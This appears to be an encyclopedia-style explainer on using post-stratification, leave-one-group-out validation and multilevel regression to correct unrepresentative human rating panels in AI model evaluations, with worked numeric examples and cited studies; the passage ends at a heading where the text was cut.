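# Post-stratification and leave-one-group-out tests of AI evaluation panels

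## What a rating panel estimates and whom it leaves out

Post-stratification and leave-one-group-out validation are statistical procedures for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample that does not resemble it. Pollsters use post-stratification to adjust for the wrong mix of respondents. Leave-one-group-out validation holds out one group in the sample to test how well the rest predicts it. Both apply to the evaluation of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers judge these models partly by what people think of their replies.

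An evaluation's panel is the group of people whose ratings or comparisons it uses, and each member is a rater. Some evaluators pay a survey company to find raters, while others open a website and accept anyone who volunteers. In both cases the evaluator wants to make a claim about a larger group, the target population, such as the patients who use a hospital's chatbot or every adult in Brazil. Panels seldom match their target population. They overrepresent some kinds of people, underrepresent others, and usually leave some out entirely.

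### From ratings to a score

The simplest panels collect absolute ratings. Each rater marks a reply acceptable or unacceptable, or grades its helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the model's score is the average. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) defines what this average should estimate as $E_t[Y]$, the mean of the rating $Y$ over the target $t$, which is the people and conversations the system will meet in use. The evaluator can compute only the mean over the source, the people who did the rating, and the two means may differ. The source mean also excludes raters who are screened out. In DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, 19 of 123 raters were removed for failing attention checks.

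Other panels compare. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, turn these votes into a ranking in two steps. They first estimate, for every pair of models, the probability that a person who sees both prefers one to the other. Then they reduce that table of probabilities to one number per model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

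$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

Here $\xi_m$ is the score of model $m$. Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that leads by one unit wins about 73% of the votes. The fitting procedure estimates the scores by maximizing the probability of the recorded votes.

The platform shows some pairs of models more often than others, so when fitting the scores, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. The resulting scores are those the models would get if every pair appeared equally often. The formula does not weight voters, so someone who votes a hundred times counts a hundred times, and a group that never visits the site has no effect on the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's rankings, lists unbiased sampling of the comparisons among the assumptions behind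 Bradley–Terry scores.

The choice of voters matters because people seem to want different things from a chatbot. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fits separate rankings for individual languages and language families, using about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of that drop may be noise, since rankings based on few votes are unstable. But grouping votes by language separated the models far more sharply than grouping them at random, which is hard to explain by chance alone. The data do not identify voters, so the analysis could not break results down by age or education and had to use the language of the prompt as a proxy for the person.

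An acceptance rate depends on when people vote as well as on who they are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The rise also appeared among voters they could follow for a month or longer, so newcomers do not explain all of it. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Two panels a year apart can therefore disagree about whether an unchanged model is acceptable, even if their members match in age, sex and country. Rankings are more stable, but they can leave out whether the replies were acceptable. Moondra and colleagues, for instance, drop the "both are bad" votes before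 fitting their rankings, so a developer cannot tell from the remaining votes whether anybody found either reply good enough.

### A population average and a value for one group

Evaluators use panel scores to support two kinds of claim. One is about the average over a whole population, for example that 70% of adults in a country would accept an AI's replies. The other is about one named group, for example that half of the adults over 55 would accept them. Guerdan and colleagues write the first as a mean and the second as a conditional mean. Their examples are the mean helpfulness rating of a customer-service chatbot and the mean coherence rating that domain experts would give.

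Good evidence about the population average can be poor evidence about a single group. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the evaluator misjudges its acceptance rate by 20 points, the estimated population average is off by only one point, but a claim about the group is off by all 20. Errors in different groups can also cancel out in the average, which doesn't help someone who wants to know about one group. Estimating the average mostly requires the right mix of people, while a claim about a specific group requires raters from that group, or a good reason to think that other people's ratings predict theirs.

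A test by OpenAI researchers shows how easily the first sort of evidence can be mistaken for the second. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries write and rate criteria for good replies to contested questions, and built a score from the criteria. They then checked the score on new replies, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. In both cohorts, raters preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is decent evidence that the score carries over, on average, to people who had no part in making it. But it gives no figure for any one of the 31 countries, which supplied fewer than ten new raters each on average. Hitzig and colleagues note that the criteria represent the people they surveyed, and that a different population would produce different scores.

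### An example with three age groups

Suppose a panel of 1,000 people judges whether a chatbot's replies are acceptable. The evaluator first sorts both the raters and the target population into cells, each defined by a combination of characteristics, such as women aged 55 and over in one country. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses only three cells, one for each age band.

| Age | Raters | Share of panel | Share of population | Acceptance rate |
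|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 600 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| 35 to 54 | 300 | 30% | 35% | 70% |
| 55 and over | 100 | 10% | 35% | 50% |

If each rater gives one verdict, 740 of the 1,000 verdicts are favourable, and the raw average is 74%. That figure is correct for the panel but too high for the population, provided the raters in each age band are typical of people their age. People under 35, who like the chatbot most, make up twice as large a share of the panel as of the population. People of 55 and over are more than a third of the population but a tenth of the panel, and they like it least.

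A panel of ten thousand raters recruited in the same way would still give about 74%, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number. The 50% for the oldest band comes from only 100 people, but it is in some ways the sounder figure because it describes the group that supplied the ratings.

The numbers are invented. The example uses age because model rankings shifted more with age than with ethnicity or politics in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), which used the same three age bands.

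### Few raters and no raters

The oldest band in the example has only a hundred raters. That is enough for a rough estimate, and an evaluator who wants a better one can recruit more. Survey researchers have worked with far more lopsided samples. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, describes a panel of Xbox users interviewed before the 2012 American presidential election. The panel was 93% male, and only 1% of its members were 65 or over. After adjustment, its estimate still came closer to the national vote than a well-known average of the polls, partly because the panel had 345,000 members, so even 1% of it provided about 3,400 observations.

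A never-sampled group is a group in the target population with no raters in the panel, and here there is nothing to enlarge or adjust. Real panels have both problems, often together:

- **Chatbot Arena.** By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. English accounted for 77% of the conversations, Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers with an interest in language models.
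- **OpenAI's panel of 1,000.** According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the first account of the panel behind CoVal, about a third of the participants lived in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English, a condition that OpenAI itself lists as a source of selection bias.
- **Meta's survey of five countries.** For Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Within each country the sample matched the nation on age, gender, education and region.

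OpenAI's panel excludes people who cannot read English by design, so they would remain a never-sampled group even if it recruited another thousand people under the same rule. Meta's survey is a much better sample of the countries it covers, and it took answers in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi as well as English. However, people living in countries it did not cover, such as Nigeria and Indonesia, could not take part.

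These cases violate the overlap condition, which requires every kind of person in the target population to have had some chance of being in the panel. Whether the condition holds depends as much on the claim as on the panel. Meta's survey comes close to meeting it for a claim about adults in the survey's five countries, but falls far short for a claim about the world's users. An evaluator who cannot recruit elsewhere can at least narrow the claim to the population the panel could have included.

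A cell can be empty even when overlap holds. A panel of 1,000 people drawn at random from a whole country will probably include nobody from a community of a few hundred, though each member had a chance of being selected. Further recruitment will eventually reach that community, but it will never reach people whom an entry rule excludes. In both cases, the evaluator has no ratings from the group until someone recruits its members.

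Guerdan and colleagues state overlap as the condition that a ratio be finite. The ratio is each kind of person's share of the target divided by their share of the panel, and the evaluator uses it to weight their ratings. In the age example, the evaluator can give the oldest raters a larger weight if the panel includes any. If it includes none, the ratio would require dividing by zero, and there would be no ratings to weight.

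Wu (2022) warns, in *Author's response to comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, that using a statistical model to predict the missing ratings from people's characteristics does not solve this problem. A model fitted to the people who took part describes only the kinds of people who had some chance of taking part. For anyone else, its predictions are extrapolations, and Wu argues that a sound conclusion then needs either outside data, such as a small validation sample, or further assumptions.

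Mercer's version of the condition, which he calls positivity, is slightly weaker. It rules out only the systematic absence of people whose answers are distinctive. If people who cannot read English judged chatbots the same way everyone else does, leaving them out would not bias the panel's estimates. That may be true for some questions, but the panel has no ratings from them to check it against.

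### Two procedures

Post-stratification adjusts a panel's ratings to reflect the mix of people in the target population. The evaluator averages the ratings within each cell, then combines those averages, weighting each by the cell's share of the population rather than its share of the panel. This requires reliable population figures for every cell, and either raters in every cell or a model to fill the gaps. The method suits claims about a population average.

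Leave-one-group-out validation tests a prediction method but does not correct its estimates. The evaluator sets aside all the ratings from one sampled group, predicts that group's average from everyone else's ratings, and compares the prediction with the group's actual average. The evaluator then restores those ratings and repeats the process for each of the other groups. The gaps show how well the method predicts people whose ratings it has not seen, which is what a claim about a never-sampled group needs. However, the test covers only groups that the panel managed to recruit.

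## Reweighting the panel to match a population

If cell $c$ makes up a share $P_c$ of the target population, and its raters give an average rating of $\bar{y}_c$, the post-stratified mean is

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_c P_c\,\bar{y}_c$$

In the age example, the weighted average is 0.30 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% + 0.35 × 50%, or 66%. The raw average was 74%, so the panel's surplus of young raters added eight percentage points.

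The evaluator can reach the same figure by weighting individual raters. Each rater in cell $c$ gets the weight $w_c = P_c / S_c$, where $S_c$ is the cell's share of the panel.

| Age | Share of population | Share of panel | Weight of each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 35 to 54 | 35% | 30% | 1.17 |
| 55 and over | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |

After reweighting, each rater under 35 has a weight of 0.5, and each rater aged 55 or over has a weight of 3.5. Weights are convenient because the same set works for every question in the evaluation. They can also be used with panels that compare models. An evaluator can apply each rater's weight to their votes when fitting Bradley–Terry scores, much as Chatbot Arena already weights votes by how often it shows each pair of models.

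### The cost in precision

A weighted panel gives a less precise average than its size suggests, because a few people carry much of the weight. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weights in the example add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 600 × 0.5² + 300 × 1.17² + 100 × 3.5², or about 1,783. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,783, or about 561.

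Computing the error directly from the three age bands gives a similar result. The 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points for the raw average and 4.0 for the weighted one, and the hundred oldest raters account for nearly three-quarters of the weighted estimate's variance. Recruiting another hundred raters from the oldest band would cut the weighted margin to 3.2 points, while recruiting them from people under 35 would leave it at about 4.0.

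Kish's rule can overstate how much weighting increases the variance. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, show that the rule works well when the cells have little to do with the answers, but weighting doesn't help in that case. When the cells predict the answers well, weighting can reduce the variance as well as the bias. A low effective sample size is a reason to recruit more people in the cells that have few, but it doesn't by itself justify going back to the raw average.

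### When a cell is empty

Now remove the hundred raters aged 55 and over. Their weight becomes a division by zero, and the post-stratified mean has an unknown in it. Writing $x$ for the acceptance rate of the oldest band,

$$\mu = 0.30 \times 80\% + 0.35 \times 70\% + 0.35\,x = 48.5\% + 0.35\,x$$

If the evaluator drops the missing band and rescales the other two shares to add up to one, they assume that people over 55 accept the replies as often as younger adults do on average. The result, 48.5 / 0.65 or 74.6%, looks just like an ordinary post-stratified estimate, but it equals the formula above with $x$ set to 74.6%. In the example, only 50% of people over 55 accept the replies, so the estimate is 8.6 points too high, a slightly larger error than that of the original panel's raw average.

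Without any assumption about the oldest band, $x$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the population average anything from 48.5% to 83.5%. This range is 35 points wide because the missing group is 35% of the population. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) derives the same kind of range for election polls, where the missing group is everyone who declines to answer. A larger poll estimates the respondents' part of the sum more precisely, but the range is never narrower than the share of people who don't respond.

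If the evaluator must report one number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range because it has the smallest worst-case error. Here the midpoint is 66%, which can be wrong by at most 17.5 points, while the rescaled 74.6% could be wrong by 26. (The midpoint equals the correct answer only because the invented rate for the oldest band happens to be 50%.)

Such ranges are often too wide to be very useful. In a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach responded, and the published margin of error was 2.8 points. If we assume nothing about the other 98.6%, Dominitz and Manski's formula gives a margin of error of about 49 points. Election polls usually come much closer than that, so it seems fair to assume something about people who don't answer, but it is hard to say how much.

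In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) agree with Wu that the analyst needs outside data or an assumption, and add that stronger assumptions lead to sharper but less credible conclusions. Suppose the evaluator makes the seemingly cautious assumption that the oldest band's acceptance rate lies within 20 points of the younger adults' 74.6%. The range shrinks to between 67.6% and 81.6%, which excludes the true value of 66%. Multilevel models base their assumption about an empty cell on patterns among the other cells.

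### Choosing the cells

Age was an easy choice in the example because it affected both who joined the panel and how they rated. Little and Vartivarian work out what happens when a characteristic affects only one of these.

| | Hardly predicts the ratings | Predicts the ratings well |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardly predicts who joins** | Little effect | Same bias, lower variance |
| **Predicts who joins** | Same bias, higher variance | Lower bias, lower variance |

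If left-handed people were rare in a panel but judged chatbots like everyone else, giving their answers more weight would add noise without correcting anything. Little and Vartivarian conclude that how well a weighting variable predicts people's answers matters more than how well it predicts who responds. Petrova and colleagues found that an AI model's rank within an age band differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One Mistral model ranked second among British raters under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

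The choice of characteristics also matters more than the choice of statistical method, at least in opinion surveys. In the Pew Research Center study *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) collected over 30,000 interviews from three commercial online panels and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality US federal surveys. The unweighted estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, and no adjustment brought this below 6. Adding political characteristics, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographics removed 1.4 points more than demographics alone. Replacing the simplest weighting method with more complex ones never reduced the error by more than 0.3 points. Larger samples hardly helped. As the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews, the average margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, but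 the average bias under one standard adjustment stayed at 6.3.

The remaining bias suggests that people who join online panels differ from others of the same age, sex, race, education and region. Weighting can then increase the error. Suppose that 75% of all people over 55 would accept the chatbot's replies, but the hundred who joined the panel are unusually hard to please and only 50% of them do. The true population average is then about 75%. The raw average of 74% is nearly right, by luck. The weighted average of 66% is nine points too low because each of these hundred raters now counts three and a half times.

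An evaluator might reduce this problem by adding a characteristic that separates the unusual raters from the rest. For AI panels, an obvious choice is how much people already use chatbots, which plausibly affects both whether they volunteer and what they think of the replies. But weighting on it requires a reliable figure for chatbot use in the target population, ideally broken down by age and the other characteristics. Censuses rarely record more than basic demographics. Even US government surveys don't measure party or ideology, so Mercer and colleagues had to build an artificial population file by combining several surveys and filling the gaps with a statistical model. Petrova and colleagues limited their panel to the United States and Britain partly because they needed census data for the weights.

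Every added characteristic also multiplies the number of cells. Three age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and ten regions make 240 cells, and a panel of 1,000 would have about four raters in each. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, advises at least 50 respondents per cell, which here would take 12,000 raters even if they were spread evenly. With fewer, one or two people can get very large weights, and some cells will be empty. Even with only ten cells, Little and Vartivarian had to discard more than a hundred simulated samples in each of the settings where response varied most between cells, because some cell had no respondents.

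The simplest remedy is to merge cells. When weighting on combinations of characteristics, the Pew Research Center team joined the two youngest age groups, reduced race and ethnicity to white and non-white, and used broader regions. But people in a merged cell all get the same weight, even if they rate differently.

Another option is raking, which needs only the population totals for each characteristic. The evaluator adjusts the weights until the panel matches the population on sex, then adjusts them again for age. The age adjustment usually upsets the match on sex, so the evaluator repeats both steps until both characteristics match closely. Kolenikov points out that many surveys described as post-stratified are really raked, and that raking doesn't guarantee the right number of people in a combined group, such as women over 55.

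Petrova and colleagues avoid fine cells in a similar way. For each AI model, they estimate how far each age band's preferences depart from the model's overall score, then average these departures, weighting each band by its census share. They do the same for ethnicity and politics, and add the three averages, suitably scaled, to the overall score. This way they don't need to know how many Hispanic Republicans are over 55, but they do assume that being over 55 changes a model's score by the same amount whatever a person's ethnicity or politics.

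### Copying the labels of underrepresented raters

Developers also use people's judgements as training data, and a model trained on a skewed panel's judgements can pick up the skew. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts post-stratification to this case. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, computes the usual weights, multiplies them by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each rater's labels that many times. With a constant of 2, the weights in the age example become 1, 2.33 and 7, which round to 1, 2 and 7. The resulting dataset has 1,900 verdicts, and 65.8% of them are favourable, close to the exact 66%.

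Eckman and colleagues tested the method by simulation. They took 3,000 English-language tweets and used 12 people's labels for each to estimate the probability $p$ that someone would call it offensive. They then invented a population with two equally common types of people. Type A calls a tweet offensive with probability $p - \beta$ and type B with probability $p + \beta$, cut off at 0 and 1. They varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.30 and built four training sets at each value:

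- **Representative:** six A labels and six B labels per tweet.
- **Skewed:** six A labels and three B labels.
- **More skewed:** nine A labels and three B labels.
- **Adjusted:** the skewed set with each B label copied once.

In the skewed set, type A supplies two-thirds of the labels but makes up half of the population, so its weight is 0.75 and type B's is 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, which is why each B label appears twice. The copies add no new opinions, so the 12 labels in the adjusted set have an effective sample size of about eight by Kish's formula.

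Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, five times on each set and tested it on 500 other tweets. They measured calibration as the gap between the model's average probability for "offensive" and the average share of people who chose that label. For models trained on either skewed set, the gap grew with $\beta$, as expected, because nine A labels and three B labels put the average too low by half of $\beta$, or up to 15 points before the cut-offs. Models trained on the adjusted set did about as well as those trained on the representative set, and their gap did not grow. The F1 score, which measures how well the model makes yes-or-no classifications, barely differed between the four sets, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

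The method did not help with hate speech, a rarer label that people applied only 16.7% of the time. Eckman and colleagues suspect there were too few positive labels for the correction to matter. When they retrained the models using only tweets the original labellers had disagreed on, the adjusted set showed signs of improvement for hate speech too.

The simulation is a favourable test because a person's type accounts for all the systematic disagreement, and the researchers know everyone's type. It shows that copying labels works when the cells capture the characteristics that affect how people label. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which characteristics these are for real labellers, and that some labellers give false information about themselves.

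### When reweighting made predictions worse

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested standard weights on real data where they could check the results. They used the language of six million Twitter users to predict four statistics for American counties: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction and the share of adults in poor or fair health. Twitter users are not typical of their counties, so the researchers weighted the users in each county to match its census figures. They then averaged the users' word frequencies in each county, trained a model on nine-tenths of the counties and predicted the statistics for the rest.

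Without weights, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the official figures. Weighting by age reduced it to 0.487, and weighting by income reduced it to 0.599. Weighting by education raised it slightly, and weighting by gender made almost no difference. Every combination of characteristics gave a lower correlation than no weighting.

Giorgi and colleagues identify two likely causes. First, they had to estimate users' characteristics from their tweets. Their models pulled these estimates towards the average of the training data, making the users look too young and too much alike. The median estimated age was 22, while surveys put the median for Twitter users at about 29. Second, some counties had only about a hundred users to divide among ten or so age or income bands, which left sparse cells and gave a few people extreme weights.

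They developed three remedies:

- **Redistribution** stretches the estimated characteristics until they match what national surveys report about Twitter users.
- **Adaptive binning** merges neighbouring bands until each has a minimum number of users.
- **Informed smoothing** calculates the weights as if the sample also contained $k$ extra people with the same mix as the county's population. Suppose a county has 100 users, and only one of them belongs to a band that makes up 15% of its population. That user's weight would be 15. With $k = 10$ it falls to 6.6.

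The table shows the average correlations before and after the first two remedies, with at least 50 users per band.

| Characteristics in the weights | Standard weights | Redistribution and merged bands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | – |
| Age | 0.487 | 0.624 |
| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.674 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| All four, raked | 0.541 | 0.634 |

With smoothing added, income weights alone reached 0.677. The share of variation explained rose by about half for life satisfaction, from 0.187 to 0.286, but by less than a tenth for each of the other three statistics. These gains may be somewhat overstated, since Giorgi and colleagues chose the settings by searching for the best results on the same four statistics. The final weights did not include age, even though the sample was much younger than the population.

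An AI evaluator can usually avoid missing demographic data by asking raters their age and education. Empty cells will still arise in any panel with many cells and few raters. Smoothing gives an empty cell a finite weight, but there are no raters to apply it to. Merging the cell with its neighbour does produce an estimate, but it assumes that the missing people resemble those in the neighbouring cell.

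## Estimating thin and empty cells with a multilevel model

A thin cell's own average is noisy, but merging the cell with its neighbours hides whatever is different about it. A multilevel model gives an estimate between the cell's own average and the merged average. It is a regression that treats group effects, the differences between each group's average rating and the overall average, as draws from a common distribution. The regression estimates the spread of these effects from the data, and the spread determines how much weight a small group's own ratings get.

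Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) uses such a model to predict the average rating in every cell, including empty ones, and then weights each prediction by the cell's population share, as in ordinary post-stratification.

### The steps of MRP

Kennedy and Gelman, in *Know your population and know your model*, explain the method to psychologists, who often have to generalize from samples of students. For an AI panel, the steps are:

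1. Ask raters for the characteristics that will define the cells, using the same categories as the census.
2. Build a table of how many people in the target population belong to each cell. Some of these cells will have no raters.
3. Fit a multilevel model that predicts ratings from the characteristics.
4. Use the fitted model to predict the average rating in every cell of the table.
5. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

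The first step is easy to get wrong. In one example, Kennedy and Gelman adjust the results of an online personality test to match the American population. They could not adjust for education, because the test did not record it, or for race, because the test and the census used different categories.

If raters accept or reject a reply, the model in the third step might be

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta_0 + a^{\text{age}} + a^{\text{sex}} + a^{\text{education}} + a^{\text{region}}\right)$$

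The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. Each rater gets the effects of their own age band, sex, education level and region. The age effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau_{\text{age}}$, and each of the other characteristics has its own $\tau$.

For the earlier panel of 1,000 raters in 240 cells, the regression estimates 19 group effects, one for each age band, sex, level of education and region, instead of 240 separate cell averages. Each of the ten regional effects draws on about a hundred raters. A cell with no raters still gets a prediction, because each of its four groups has raters in other cells.

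Kennedy and Gelman demonstrate the procedure on an invented university of 4,222 students, whose average anxiety about mathematics is 26.7 on a scale from 10 to 50. A sample of 300 students, whose mix of genders and subjects differs from the university's, has an average of 28.4, which is 1.7 points too high. The MRP estimate is 25.9, which is 0.8 points too low.

### How far a small group moves towards the average

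Partial pooling means pulling a group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has few raters. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single set of groups, working directly with acceptance rates. If $\mu$ is the overall average and a group's $n$ raters have an average of $\bar{y}$, the group's estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{group}} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}\,(\bar{y} - \mu)$$

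The fraction is the weight on the group's own ratings. $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true group effects, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of ratings within a group, so $\sigma^2/n$ is the sampling variance of the group's average, which shrinks as the group gets more raters.

Suppose that 70% of people accept the replies overall and that group effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, so $\mu$ is 0.70 and $\tau$ is 0.05. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is about 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If a group of 20 raters has an acceptance rate of 50%, the weight on its own ratings is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.21/20), or 0.19, and its estimate is 0.70 − 0.19 × 0.20, or about 0.66.

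| Raters in the group | Their acceptance rate | Weight on their own ratings | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.70 | ±0.10 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.66 | ±0.09 |
| 84 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | ±0.07 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.53 | ±0.04 |

The model raises the group's estimate from 50% to 66% because a low average from 20 raters is more likely to come from an unlucky draw than from an unusual group. Chance alone gives the average a standard error of about 10 points, while true differences between groups are typically half that size. Across many such groups, the pooled estimates have a typical error of 4.5 points, compared with 10.2 for the raw averages.

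That gain is an average over groups, and pooling makes the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual. If the true rate in this group is 50%, the pooled estimate is 16 points too high. Partial pooling can improve the estimate for a whole population and still mislead someone who wants to know about one small, distinctive group. The remedy is to add raters from that group, which in this example needs 84 before its own ratings count as much as everyone else's.

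The estimate also depends heavily on $\tau$. If $\tau$ were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the estimate from the same 20 raters would be 0.56. An evaluator who reports a pooled estimate for a small group should report $\tau$ with it.

### A group with no raters

When $n$ is zero, the estimate is the overall average, which in the example is 0.70, with a 95% range of about 0.60 to 0.80. Both the estimate and its range come entirely from people in other groups. Their ratings determine the average, and the differences between the sampled groups determine $\tau$, which sets the width of the range.

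The range is reliable only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the missing group's ratings, we have no reason to think it differs in kind from the sampled groups. The earlier example with three age bands shows how this assumption can fail. Without the oldest band, the evaluator sees only the two younger ones, at 80% and 70%, which have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Taken at face value, this puts the missing band at 75%, give or take 14 points, but the true figure is 50%, well below that range.

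Two groups are too few to estimate $\tau$, and an analysis that accounted for this would give a much wider range. More groups make the estimate of $\tau$ steadier, but they don't help if whatever kept the missing group out of the panel also makes its opinions unusual.

The evaluator can do better than the overall average with a group-level predictor, a fact about the group itself that is available even when none of its members took part. For a country, this might be the share of adults who already use chatbots. The model then assumes that group averages scatter around a line:

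$$\mu_{\text{group}} \sim N\left(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x_{\text{group}},\ \tau^2\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{group}}$ is the country's level of chatbot use compared with the average country, and $\tau$ now measures only the spread that the predictor doesn't explain. Suppose acceptance rises by two points for every ten-point increase in use, and $\tau$ is 0.03. For a country with no raters and use 30 points below average, the model predicts 0.64, give or take 0.06. Without the predictor, the estimate would be 0.70 and less precise.

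For a group that was never sampled, a multilevel model predicts the overall average plus an adjustment from the group-level predictors. Estimating that adjustment well requires enough sampled groups to establish the slope, and the missing group's predictor values must not be far outside the range of the sampled groups. With a panel from five countries, the slope is estimated from only five points. If people in all five use chatbots heavily, the prediction for a country where few people do is an extrapolation.

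The data have to contain the variation that the model is supposed to adjust for. Kennedy and Gelman also warn that if young and old people respond differently and the sample contains only undergraduates, MRP is not suitable for estimating a population average, though it may still work for undergraduates.

### The Xbox election poll

MRP's best-known success with a badly skewed sample is the 2012 Xbox poll that Mercer describes. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) ran the poll and explain the adjustment in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. Over 45 days, about 345,000 panel members gave 750,148 interviews. Women were 7% of the panel but 53% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the panel but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

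Wang and colleagues sorted respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This makes 176,256 cells, so even such a large panel had only about two people per cell. They fitted one multilevel model to predict whether a person supported either major candidate and another to predict whether that candidate was Barack Obama. Each model had only 74 group effects, plus a group-level predictor, Obama's 2008 vote share in the person's state. With this predictor, the model can predict different levels of support in Texas and Massachusetts before it uses answers from either state.

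The population weights had to include party and past vote, so Wang and colleagues took the weights from the 2008 exit polls, which covered 101,638 voters. They chose the 2008 data over the 2012 exit poll because it would have been available during the campaign.

The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's national support was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points. For groups defined by one characteristic, such as sex or race, the median gap between the Xbox estimates and the 2012 exit poll was 1.5 points, and for groups defined by two it was 2.4.

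Support for Obama among women aged 65 and over was especially hard to estimate. The panel included only about 240 of them, if women were as rare among the oldest respondents as in the whole panel. The adjusted estimate of their support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The model could use data from all the women in the panel and from everyone aged 65 or over, as well as each person's reported party and past vote.

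The Xbox estimates were further from the exit poll for some larger groups. The estimate for white moderates was seven points above it. The biggest gaps were in small groups such as liberal Republicans, where the exit poll is also unreliable.

A more recent election poll used a far smaller sample. In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) used a language model to infer the characteristics and voting intentions of 1,054 users of the social network X from their posts, then adjusted the results with MRP. The sample averaged about 20 people per state, as few as in the small group above. The final poll before the 2024 presidential election correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests. Most states were never in much doubt, though, so counting correct winners is a less demanding test than measuring the size of the errors.

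These polls are good evidence that MRP can correct for thin cells, but weaker evidence that it works for groups that were never sampled, because the Xbox panel included at least some older women and some people from every state. Elections also suit the method unusually well, because party and past vote are very strong predictors of how someone will vote and each state's earlier results are public. Chatbot evaluators have no comparable predictors or past results to use.

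### HUMAINE

The most detailed use of these ideas in AI evaluation is HUMAINE, the project behind the age comparisons by Petrova and colleagues, who work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Between them, 23,404 participants compared 28 AI models. The researchers recruited them in 22 strata, all of them specific to the United States or Britain:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
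| **Age** | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| **Ethnicity** | White, African American, Asian, Hispanic | White, Black, Asian, Other |
| **Politics** | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

The recruiters aimed for equal numbers of raters in every stratum, so small groups such as Green voters had far more raters than they would have had in a random sample. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

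Each participant chose a topic and held a conversation of at least three turns with two unnamed AI models, which received the same messages. The participant then chose the better model, or called a tie, on each of five questions: task performance, style, conversational flow, trust and safety, and overall winner. Ties made up about 10% of the answers on the overall winner and 65% of those on trust and safety, perhaps because safety never came up in most conversations.

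#### The equations

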